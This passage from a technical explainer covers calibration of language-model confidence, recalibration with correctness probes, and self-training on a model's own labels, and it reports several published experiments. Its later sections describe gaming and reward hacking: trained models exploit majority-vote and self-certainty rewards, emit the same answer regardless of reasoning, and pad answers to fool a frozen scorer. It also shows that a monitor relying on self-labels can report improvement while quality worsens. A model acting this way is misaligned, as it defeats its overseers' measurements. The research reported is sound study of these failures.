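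Open models give a less favourable picture. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used MMLU, a set of exam-style questions with four options, and scored the models' confidence in every option instead of only the chosen one. One option in four is right, so a constant 25% again scores 0.19. These are the Brier scores for the chat versions of six models:

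| Model | Token probability | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

For every model, the stated percentages were worse than a constant. Token probability had an advantage here, because the probabilities of the four letters can't add up to more than 1. With the other two methods, the model judged each option separately and could be confident in several at once.

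Earlier research found that chat training damages calibration, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues confirm it for these models. The expected calibration error of token probability was on average 13 percentage points higher after chat training, and putting the question in chat format added almost three more.

### Overconfidence in one's own answer

The same researchers then tested whether a model is more confident in an answer because the answer is its own. They showed each model a question with one of the options as the answer. In one version, the answer appeared as the model's earlier reply, and in the other the user supplied it. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, when the answer appeared to be the model's own:

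| Method | Confidence, six open models | Calibration error, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | Calibration error, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Choice of words, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 26.1 | 22.2 | 11.3 |

When the answers were presented as the open models' own, the models' average confidences in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. When the user supplied the answers, the sums were between 135% and 243%.

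This experiment isolates the effect of attribution fairly well, since the options are the same in both versions. But each model had to treat all four options as its own answers, including ones it would never have picked. The wording also differed slightly, because the model rated "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This takes no extra effort and lowers the calibration error, but so will anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence. They found no clear difference between the models' confidence in right answers and in wrong ones, so the method may correct the overall level of confidence without making mistakes easier to find.

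Kim and Kang, who didn't tell the models whose answer they were rating, found a smaller bias. When a model had answered a question wrongly, its stated confidence in that answer was about the same as in the correct one, and 4.4 points higher than in another model's wrong answer. Kim and Kang suggest that the model is agreeing with its own belief, which it can do without recognising itself as the author. If so, hiding the author removes only part of the bias, because the model's false belief also affects its rating.

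The stated confidence also differed little between correct answers and plausible wrong ones. It was only 5.6 points higher for the correct answer on average, and in 46% of pairs it was the same for both.

Models that grade answers show a similar preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge favoured its own model's answers, placing them 1.22 positions closer to first than the other judges did. This result concerns rankings and can't be converted into a calibration error. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) proposes having all models give confidence scores to the same pool of answers, which separates a model's skill at judging from its skill at answering. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for the confidence before the model answers, so that it can't be biased towards an answer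 already given.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

If a score is too high, the usual remedy is recalibration, which replaces each confidence value with a better one. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) work out how much recalibration can achieve and how to do it without labels from deployment.

Let Y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let P be its original confidence, and let τ(P) be the recalibrated value. Let q(P) be the true share of right answers at confidence P. Finally, let Z stand for everything a predictor could use about the prompt and the answer, and let m(Z) be the probability that the answer is right given all of it. The squared risk is then

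E[(Y − τ(P))²] = N + I + E[(τ(P) − q(P))²].

- N = E[Var(Y | Z)] is outcome noise, which even the best predictor can't remove.
- I = E[Var(m(Z) | P)] is information hidden by the score. It is large when answers with the same confidence have very different chances of being right.
- The last term is the mapping error, the squared distance between the reported confidence and the true share.

The mapping error is Murphy's reliability term, and N + I is what he called uncertainty minus resolution. Recalibration changes only the mapping error.

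Dey and colleagues illustrate this with a model that states the same confidence for every answer. It is right 80% of the time, and the remaining 20% are all questions on which it confuses minutes with hours. If the stated confidence is 0.9, the risk is

0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.008 + 0.162 = 0.17.

Lowering the confidence to 0.8 gives

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16.

The model is now perfectly calibrated, and the mapping error of 0.01 is gone. But like the always-cat model's confidence, the score doesn't help find the mistakes. The remaining risk of 0.16 comes entirely from hidden information. A predictor that identified which questions involve converting minutes to hours would have a risk of 0.

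Engineers often want recalibration to preserve the order of the scores, since they may have already tested the ranking. This constraint can add a fourth term. If answers with confidence 0.9 are right less often than answers with confidence 0.7, an order-preserving map can't reverse their order, so it has to give both the same value. Dey and colleagues call the resulting loss the pooling gap.

### A probe that supplies the labels

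To recalibrate for new conditions, an engineer needs to know q(P) there, which normally takes labels. Dey and colleagues use a correctness probe instead, a second model that predicts whether an answer is right. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the probe on labelled source prompts. It can use more than the confidence, for example the language model's internal activations.
2. Run the probe on answers to unlabelled prompts from the new conditions. Its predictions are the surrogate labels.
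3. Fit the order-preserving map from the original confidence to these surrogate labels that has the smallest squared error.
4. In deployment, apply the map to the original confidence. The probe is no longer necessary.

The map averages the probe's predictions at each confidence level, so the probe can be wrong about individual answers as long as its average error at each level is small. In the minutes-and-hours example, a probe that predicts 0.8 for every answer misses the whole family of mistakes and still produces the best possible map.

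In a simulation, Dey and colleagues built three probes with the same mean squared error. For two of them, the errors cancelled at each confidence level, and with 2,000 unlabelled prompts the recalibrated scores had a risk within 0.00004 of the best possible. The third probe was 0.08 too high everywhere, which left an excess risk of 0.0064, compared with 0.0004 for the original score. Recalibrating with this probe therefore made the score much worse, and more unlabelled prompts would not have helped.

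Without labels, we can't tell which kind of probe we have. Dey and colleagues prove that two populations can be indistinguishable by the probe and the score but differ in how often answers at the same confidence level are right. Garg and colleagues found the same obstacle to estimating accuracy.

Dey and colleagues ran their main tests with real models on 500 labelled source prompts and 500 unlabelled target prompts, collecting eight answers per prompt from Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The original confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The table shows the squared risk for two of the three shifts. The first is from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to the harder MATH competition problems. The second is from general knowledge and history to science.

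| Shift | Model | Original score | Map from source labels | Map from probe labels | Probe used directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K to MATH | Llama | 0.247 | 0.238 | 0.219 | 0.200 |
| | Qwen | 0.176 | 0.185 | 0.165 | 0.148 |
| History to science | Llama | 0.325 | 0.099 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| | Qwen | 0.253 | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.074 |

In all six combinations, including a shift from easy to harder MATH problems, the map from surrogate labels had a risk 4.9% to 16.4% lower than the map from source labels. On the science questions, however, much of the improvement over the original score came from ordinary recalibration. Using the probe directly was better every time, because the map discards all the probe's information beyond the original confidence.

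The gains were less clear elsewhere:

- On BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and ARC (school science questions), Dey and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Maps from a probe that read the models' internal activations had no clear advantage over the best simple recalibration.
- In another test, they reworded problems but kept each model's answers fixed. Maps from probe labels had a higher estimated risk than the alternatives in all six main comparisons, and four of the differences were statistically clear.
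- With a different starting score, surrogate labels lowered Llama's overall risk on harder MATH problems by about 0.006 but raised it by 0.005 on the prealgebra problems.

In one experiment the probe was the model's own P(True). Qwen 2.5 3B judged its answers to MATH problems, and Dey and colleagues calibrated those judgements on 500 labelled source answers. Used directly, the judgements had a risk of 0.155, compared with 0.213 for token probability and 0.197 for the map. Each judgement took 0.04 seconds, compared with 11 seconds to generate an answer, so there was little reason to use the map instead. A model's judgement of its own answer can evidently be a useful surrogate, at least after some true labels have corrected its level.

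### Why agreement with the probe cannot choose between two scores

After recalibrating, an engineer has to decide whether the new score is better than the old one. The convenient method of picking the score closest to the probe's predictions will always select the probe if it is a candidate, because its predictions match themselves exactly.

Let a and b be two scores and g the probe's prediction for the same answer. Expanding the squared loss of a around g gives

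(Y − a)² = (a − g)² + 2(a − g)(g − Y) + (g − Y)².

The last term is the same for b, so it drops out when we subtract one risk from the other:

risk(a) − risk(b) = **E[(a − g)²] − E[(b − g)²]** + 2E[(a − b)(g − Y)].

The part in bold is the difference between the two scores' disagreements with the probe, which can be computed without labels. The rest depends on Y and is zero if the probe's errors are unrelated to the difference between the two scores. Otherwise, it can reverse the result.

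In the minutes-and-hours example, suppose that for every answer a is 0.9, b is 0.8 and the probe predicts 0.9. The part in bold is 0 − 0.01 = −0.01, which on its own would rank a, the worse score, ahead of b. The rest is 2 × 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.02. Together they give the true difference, 0.17 − 0.16 = +0.01.

Estimating the missing term from a few true labels turns the comparison into prediction-powered inference. In one of Dey and colleagues' simulations, the true difference was 0.0004, the biased probe gave −0.0028, and the corrected estimate averaged 0.0004. The corrected estimate varied up to 20% less than an estimate from labels alone when the probe was good, and 30% more when the probe's predictions were reversed.

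### When to adopt a new score

Dey and colleagues' adoption rule uses only true labels and a bet like the one behind anytime-valid bounds. For each candidate score, a gambler starts with $1. Each labelled prompt multiplies the money by

1 − s × D/B,

where D is the candidate's squared loss minus the original score's, B is the largest size that D could have, and s is a stake between 0 and 1. (The actual rule averages over five stakes.) If the candidate is no better than the original, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the threshold for a single candidate is again $20. With ten candidates it is $200, which keeps the chance of certifying any useless candidate to at most 5%. The engineer has to fix the number of labelled prompts in advance.

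Dey and colleagues tested the rule by repeating the decision on stored answers, varying which prompts were labelled and how many. They call each such choice an allocation. They compared the rule with an empirical Bernstein bound, a standard confidence bound that uses the observed variance.

| Result over 47,400 allocations | Betting | Bernstein bound |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted a score that was better on separate test data | 42.95% | 15.09% |
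| Same, with 250 labelled prompts | 66.73% | 16.81% |
| Same, with 500 labelled prompts | 79.28% | 37.82% |
| Adopted a score that was worse | 0 | 0 |

The allocations reuse the same answers many times, so they amount to far fewer than 47,400 independent tests. In simulations where the true risks were known, betting needed half as many labels as the Bernstein bound in three cases and a quarter as many in the fourth.

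Almost none of these adoptions were of recalibrated confidence scores. In 99.3% of them, the rule chose a predictor that uses richer inputs, and it chose a map from probe labels in only 125 of 20,356. Adding the probe's predictions on unlabelled prompts to the bet also lowered the adoption rate slightly, to 40.11%. When the starting score had already been through a round of supervised training and recalibration, no method adopted anything in 117,000 allocations. In those cases, the possible gains were below 0.001 and the tests had at most 100 labelled prompts.

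### Lower risk without better decisions

People usually use confidence scores to decide which answers a person should review. Suppose a review costs c and always finds the truth, while accepting a wrong answer costs 1. The expected cost of accepting an answer is 1 minus its confidence, so the rule is to accept it when its confidence is at least 1 − c.

With a review cost of 0.10, the cutoff is 0.90. On the harder MATH problems, Qwen's highest possible score was 0.900015 under the map fitted on the source prompts, and the rule accepted 73% of its answers. Refitting the map on the new prompts hardly changed the squared risk, but it lowered the highest possible score to 0.899516, so the rule sent every answer to review.

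The rule also failed in other cases. On ARC, with a review cost of 0.05, it accepted none of Mistral 7B's answers after recalibration. On BoolQ, with a review cost of 0.50, using the recalibrated scores of two models led to higher losses than accepting every answer. For Llama on ARC, a richer predictor that used the model's internal activations led to worse decisions than a simpler one at every review cost.

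An order-preserving map doesn't change which answers have the lowest confidence, so a cutoff on the original score can accept any set of answers that a cutoff on the mapped score can. Labels might therefore be more useful for choosing the original score's cutoff directly than for fitting the map. For the score with earlier supervised training, Dey and colleagues found that choosing the cutoff directly gave a lower average loss in 23 of 24 settings when both methods used the same number of labels.

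Language models that decide for themselves whether to answer can also fail to use a good confidence score. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that the models' stated confidence and its Brier score stayed about the same, but the models failed to decline questions that were no longer worth the risk.

### Finding the mistakes a score hides

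Dey and colleagues' last tool is an audit for hidden information. It starts from the residual r, defined as Y minus the confidence. In the minutes-and-hours example with a confidence of 0.8, the residual is −0.8 for the conversion questions and +0.2 for the rest. These residuals average to zero overall, so a calibration check does not detect a problem.

The audit instead averages the product

r × r′ × k

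over pairs of answers to different prompts, where k measures how similar the two cases are. If k is 1 for two questions of the same kind and 0 otherwise, the average in the example is (0.2 × −0.8)² + (0.8 × 0.2)² = 0.051. If residuals have nothing to do with the kind of question, the expected average is zero. The audit leaves out pairs of answers to the same prompt, because these often share mistakes and would make a good score look faulty.

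In a simulation with two groups of questions, the confidence was 0.05 too low for one and 0.05 too high for the other. The audit detected these errors in 13% of runs with 100 labelled prompts, 44% with 500 and 98% with 2,000. It can only find errors related to the features that go into k, so without the type of question among those features, it would have missed the errors involving minutes and hours.

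A related audit of Qwen's answers to MATH problems searched for groups of answers with large residuals and found an unexpected group of 510 very long answers. Their average confidence was 0.916, but only 1.2% were right. Dey and colleagues inspected 20 long answers, and all of them had reached the limit of 1,024 tokens before giving a final result. The confidence was a token probability, and the text of an unfinished calculation can be highly predictable even though it contains no answer. Finding the group took 1,144 labelled answers, but flagging every answer of exactly 1,024 tokens picks out nearly the same ones without labels.

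## What happens to confidence when a model trains on its own labels

Most of the cases so far used self-labels to measure a model or its data, without changing the model. Engineers also train models on their own self-labels. A model trained this way can lower its measured loss by becoming more accurate or just by becoming more confident, so the loss alone doesn't show which happened.

The simplest method is pseudo-labelling, which Dong-Hyun Lee described for neural networks in 2013. The model labels each unlabelled example with its most likely class, keeps the labels it is confident about (a common cutoff is 0.95) and trains on them as if they were true. Entropy minimisation, a related method, penalises uncertain predictions on unlabelled data. *CoVar* (Liu, He and Liu, 2026) explains that this pushes the boundary between classes away from regions with many examples, which helps if the classes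 form separate clusters.

Both methods can reinforce mistakes. If a model confidently labels a fox as a dog and trains on that label, it becomes more confident that foxes are dogs. Researchers call this confirmation bias. A higher cutoff removes some wrong labels, but Liu and colleagues point out that it also leaves fewer examples to learn from, and an overconfident model can make mistakes above any cutoff.

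### What each self-label does to a forecast

Suppose a model gives the forecast f and the label comes from a distribution g. The expected Brier loss is ½(1 − 2f·g + ‖f‖²), and its gradient with respect to f is

f − g.

Training moves the forecast against the gradient, which means towards g. With true labels, g is the true distribution q, so the forecast improves. The self-labels have different effects:

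- A soft self-label that stays fixed during the step has g = f, so the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing.
- If the soft self-label changes along with the forecast, the loss is ½(1 − ‖f‖²). Its lowest value is 0, which the model reaches by giving one class a probability of 1, whether or not that class is right.
- A hard self-label puts all of g on the model's current guess, so the forecast moves towards certainty in that guess.

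The overconfident loan forecast from earlier, f = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with true probabilities q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), shows the size of these effects. Here is one training step that moves the probabilities by 0.3 times the gradient, keeping their sum at 1:

| Label used in training | New forecast | Loss measured with that label | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | (0.64, 0.23, 0.13) | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.32 |
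| Soft self-label, fixed | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.34 → 0.34 |
| Soft self-label, moving | (0.81, 0.16, 0.03) | 0.23 → 0.16 | 0.34 → 0.38 |
| Hard self-label | (0.79, 0.14, 0.07) | 0.07 → 0.03 | 0.34 → 0.37 |

In the last two rows, the forecast gets worse while the measured loss falls, so a monitor that used the same self-labels would show an improvement.

Training on its own hard labels can help an underconfident model for a while. If the forecast is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), this training first lowers the true expected loss from 0.26 to about 0.23. If it continues until the model is certain, the loss rises to 0.30.

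The log loss has the same problem. With a moving soft self-label, its expected value is the entropy of the forecast, so minimising it also rewards certainty. TENT, the adaptation method discussed earlier, minimises this entropy.

In real training, however, all of a network's forecasts depend on the same parameters, so labels for easy examples can improve the forecasts for hard ones. Many methods also label a clean image and then train the model on a distorted copy. The model's forecasts for the two images differ, so even a fixed soft label can change the model during training.

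### Classifiers that follow a changing world

Self-training can plausibly help when data change gradually. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) illustrates this with two clusters of points that slowly rotate. A classifier trained only at the start eventually gets most points wrong. If it labels the points after each small rotation and retrains on those labels, its boundary turns with the clusters. This works even though the link between inputs and labels changes, because the unlabelled points show where the clusters have moved.

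Malware also changes over time, and true labels arrive late because analysts can't keep up with new files. Alam and colleagues retrained malware detectors every month on the original labelled data and the detectors' own confident labels. They set a lower confidence cutoff for malware than for harmless files because confidence had fallen more on malware, and they adjusted both cutoffs as average confidence changed.

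The table shows F1 scores for XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on two collections of Android apps:

| Labels for monthly retraining | Drebin | APIGraph |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 44.9 | 66.5 |
| The model's own labels | 57.1 | 73.2 |
| 50 true labels, chosen at random | 62.5 | 79.2 |
| 50 true labels, for the least confident predictions | 81.3 | 88.7 |
| The same 50 true labels plus the model's own | 81.7 | 89.4 |
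| True labels for every app | 68.3 | 85.5 |

Self-labels helped a lot compared with doing nothing, but 50 random true labels a month helped more. Once the model had 50 well-chosen true labels, its own labels added less than one point. (It is odd that 50 chosen labels did better than labels for every app. The two results come from separate experiments, so the comparison may not be fair.)

Older self-training methods sometimes made malware detection much worse. On EMBER, a collection of Windows files, one of them ended up flagging 92% of harmless files as malware. Its F1 score was 69.7, compared with at least 86.3 for the three models that did not adapt. Even the new method accumulated errors. On APIGraph, where the test period lasted more than five years, XGBoost's false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 2.3%.

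To keep the model from becoming overconfident, Alam and colleagues added mixup, which blends pairs of training examples and their labels. Their plots show that XGBoost was better calibrated on APIGraph with mixup. But over the first six months of the test, removing mixup lowered XGBoost's F1 score only from 86.7 to 86.5, while a neural network's score fell from 85.2 to 81.5.

### Calibrating the labels before training on them

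*CaliMatch* (Bae, Kim and Do, 2025) uses true labels to correct the model's confidence throughout training. After each pass through the data, the method measures how often the model is right at each confidence level on a labelled validation set. If the model's most confident predictions are right 80% of the time, the training target for labelled images with that confidence becomes 0.8 instead of 1. The model trains on its own labels for unlabelled images only where its corrected confidence is above 0.95 and the image seems to belong to a known class.

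They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with 60% of the unlabelled images coming from classes missing from the labelled data. Training on labelled images alone gave 60.2% accuracy. OpenMatch, a similar self-training method without the corrections, reached 65.7% with a calibration error of 0.256. The corrected version reached 68.6% with a calibration error of 0.025.

Better calibration did not always bring a large gain in accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, calibration error fell from 0.413 to 0.233, but accuracy rose only from 44.0% to 44.7%. Still, these results are good evidence that confidence can remain usable during self-training when a labelled set keeps correcting it.

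Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DA-Cal*, compared hard and soft self-labels directly. Their models assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. The models learned from labelled images in a computer game and then trained on unlabelled photographs of real streets. A slowly updated copy of each model supplied the self-labels. Accuracy here is the average overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class:

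| Self-labels | Overlap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 68.3% | 0.126 |
| Soft | 61.3% | 0.086 |
| Soft, recalibrated | 67.5% | 0.068 |
| Hard and recalibrated soft together | 69.4% | 0.058 |

Hard labels gave better predictions but worse confidence estimates than ordinary soft labels. This is consistent with the gradients, since a hard label pushes the model towards a definite answer, while a soft label close to the model's own forecast barely changes it.

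Li and colleagues attribute the poor overlap with soft labels mainly to miscalibration, arguing that perfectly calibrated soft labels would be equivalent to hard labels on average. That equivalence holds only if each hard label is drawn at random from the model's probabilities. The experiment always used the most likely class as the hard label, which differs from the soft label even when calibration is perfect. So the argument doesn't prove that miscalibration was a large part of the problem, but it probably was, because recalibrating the soft labels recovered most of the lost overlap.

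### Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, each answer gets a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. For maths problems, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 if not. Without reference answers, the reward can be 1 for matching the model's most common answer, which is a hard self-label chosen by majority vote.

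Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 8 times in 10 and the right answer twice. Before answering, it states a confidence s. If "correct" means matching the majority, its expected loss is

0.8(1 − s)² + 0.2s²,

which is lowest at s = 0.8. The model therefore learns to state 80% when its accuracy is 20%. Measured with true labels, that confidence has an expected loss of 0.52, compared with 0.16 for stating 20%.

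The result is worse if the model states its confidence after answering and can recognise its usual answer. It then gets the lowest loss by stating 100% confidence in that answer and 0% in any other, even when its usual answer is wrong.

Training on the majority vote also changes the model's answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that, for a single question, the reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right, and uses this result to explain why models trained on majority votes collapse. If eight of ten sampled answers give the same wrong result before training, all ten do afterward, so the agreement rate no longer shows any uncertainty.

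Even so, these rewards can work surprisingly well at first. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 maths problems. One version received a reward for self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities for each next token are from uniform. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Reward | School maths | Competition maths | Programming |
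|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

On maths, training on the majority vote worked about as well as training on true answers, and training on self-certainty worked slightly less well. The self-certainty version reached 81.1% and 61.8% on the two maths tests after ten updates, and further training did not raise its maths scores. Some of the gain may have come from learning to write usable answers. A smaller model in the same study at first produced repetitive nonsense and solved almost none of the problems.

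Self-certainty rose for both right and wrong answers, so a cutoff chosen before training would be out of date. It also ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than it did in the model trained on true answers. Self-certainty isn't a probability, so the experiment can't show whether calibration improved.

### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer, using a majority-vote reward on about 17,400 competition problems, and tested it on three other sets. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the model's reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

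An accuracy estimate based on agreement would have peaked just as the model stopped solving problems. The estimate is the same number as the reward here, so training the model to raise it makes it useless as a measure of accuracy.

Confidence can become uninformative even when accuracy doesn't collapse. Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on the 30 unlabelled problems of a single test. Accuracy stayed high, but for nearly every problem the model ended up giving the same answer on every attempt, so agreement between attempts could no longer show which answers were wrong.

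Other studies found similar failures. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on majority votes learned to give "0" as its final answer even after correct reasoning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority votes and self-certainty on several models and subjects. Under prolonged training, only a model specialised in maths stayed stable with majority votes, and even that model collapsed with self-certainty after about 200 updates. Zhao and colleagues reported stable training with self-certainty, but one pass through their problems takes only about 59 updates, so training length may partly explain the disagreement.

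Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set. This took only 1% of the problems, or about 170, and the model was then also close to its best on the other tests.
- They took the majority votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels throughout. Training was more stable and the results were similar.
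- They trained on the easiest third of the problems, which greatly delayed the collapse. The model's own agreement was good enough to pick them.

Freezing the source of the reward doesn't always help. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score self-certainty, the trained model learned to raise its score by adding an easy, already solved problem to its answers, and accuracy collapsed after about 100 updates. Frozen labels probably avoid this because only one final answer matches each label, while a frozen scorer gives a score to any text, including text written to exploit it.

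### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

The argument that majority votes only strengthen existing beliefs is based on looking at one question at a time. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, object that each training update combines many questions. They cite an earlier method, TTRL, which used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's majority answers on 500 maths problems went from 66.4% to 85.2% correct. After training, even its single answers were more accurate on average than its majority answers had been before, so the model must have learned something from one problem that helped with others.

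Their explanation is that wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while right labels share a direction. Suppose each of 256 questions adds 0.15 in the shared direction, for a total of about 38. If 64 of the questions have wrong labels, and each wrong label adds an error of length 1 in a random direction, the errors add up to only about √64 = 8. If those errors all pointed the same way, they would add up to 64.

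To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated the update that majority votes and true labels would each produce from the same answers. They measured agreement by the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. After correcting for the random choice of questions, the cosine was between 1.00 and 1.01 for five models. (The correction can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

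They then flipped a random 20% of the true labels, which left the cosine at 1.01. When they instead flipped 20% according to answer length, so that the errors followed a common rule, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% by the same rule, the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

This also suggests why self-certainty is riskier than voting. A self-certainty reward favours confident answers to every question, so its errors have something in common. Its cosine was 0.90 on one Qwen model, but it was below 0.8 on two Llama models even after a correction for answer length.

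Majority votes gave a good direction at each update but led to a worse final model than true labels did. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 20 updates with each type of label. On the 500 maths problems, the share of correct majority answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with true labels. The errors from successive updates also shared a small component, so they accumulated slightly faster than random errors would.

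The same experiment gives a rough measure of calibration if we treat the agreement rate as the model's confidence. At the start, confidence exceeded accuracy by 9 percentage points. When the model trained on majority votes, the gap grew to 15 points in 20 updates. When it trained on true labels, the gap stayed at 9 to 10. Overconfidence grew while the model was still improving, well before any collapse.

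Batch size may help explain why these results differ from the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed. They used 16 questions per update, compared with 256 here. In the example above, 16 questions would add 2.4 in the shared direction, and four wrong labels would add an error almost as large, about 2. The models and the lengths of training also differed, so this is only a possible explanation.

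### A Brier reward with true labels

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. The model gives an answer and a confidence s, and receives

reward = C − (s − C)²,

where C is 1 if the answer is truly correct and 0 if not. For an answer with a probability p of being correct, the best confidence is s = p, because the Brier loss is strictly proper. The expected reward is then

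p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the model gains nothing by choosing a bad answer and reporting low confidence in it. The Brier term alone would allow that strategy, since a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has no loss. Replacing the Brier loss with the log loss would allow it again. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a certainly wrong one would get 0.

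Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They compared the Brier reward with an ordinary reward for correct answers:

| | Ordinary reward | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
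| Calibration error on six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward used true labels, but the confidence of the model trained on it was useless for finding mistakes. Training on true labels keeps confidence calibrated only if the reward depends on the confidence. The Brier reward fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement was in the overall level of confidence, since stating 62% for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.24. On the other datasets the model's confidence was still off by 0.21, so anyone relying on it for new kinds of question would need some true labels for those questions too.

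With majority votes in place of true labels, the same formula would have the opposite effect. If the model's answers match the majority at a rate of a, and the model states a as its confidence before answering, the expected reward is a². The model could then earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer every time with 100% confidence.

P(True), a model's own judgement of whether its answer is right, is another possible substitute for the true label. Training the stated percentage s to match a fixed P(True) value t minimises (s − t)², so s becomes as well or as poorly calibrated as t. This could help, because P(True) had a better Brier score than the stated percentage in all six open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. In four of them, however, it was worse than a constant 25%. If training could also change P(True), the two numbers could agree at any value, including 100%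 for a wrong answer.
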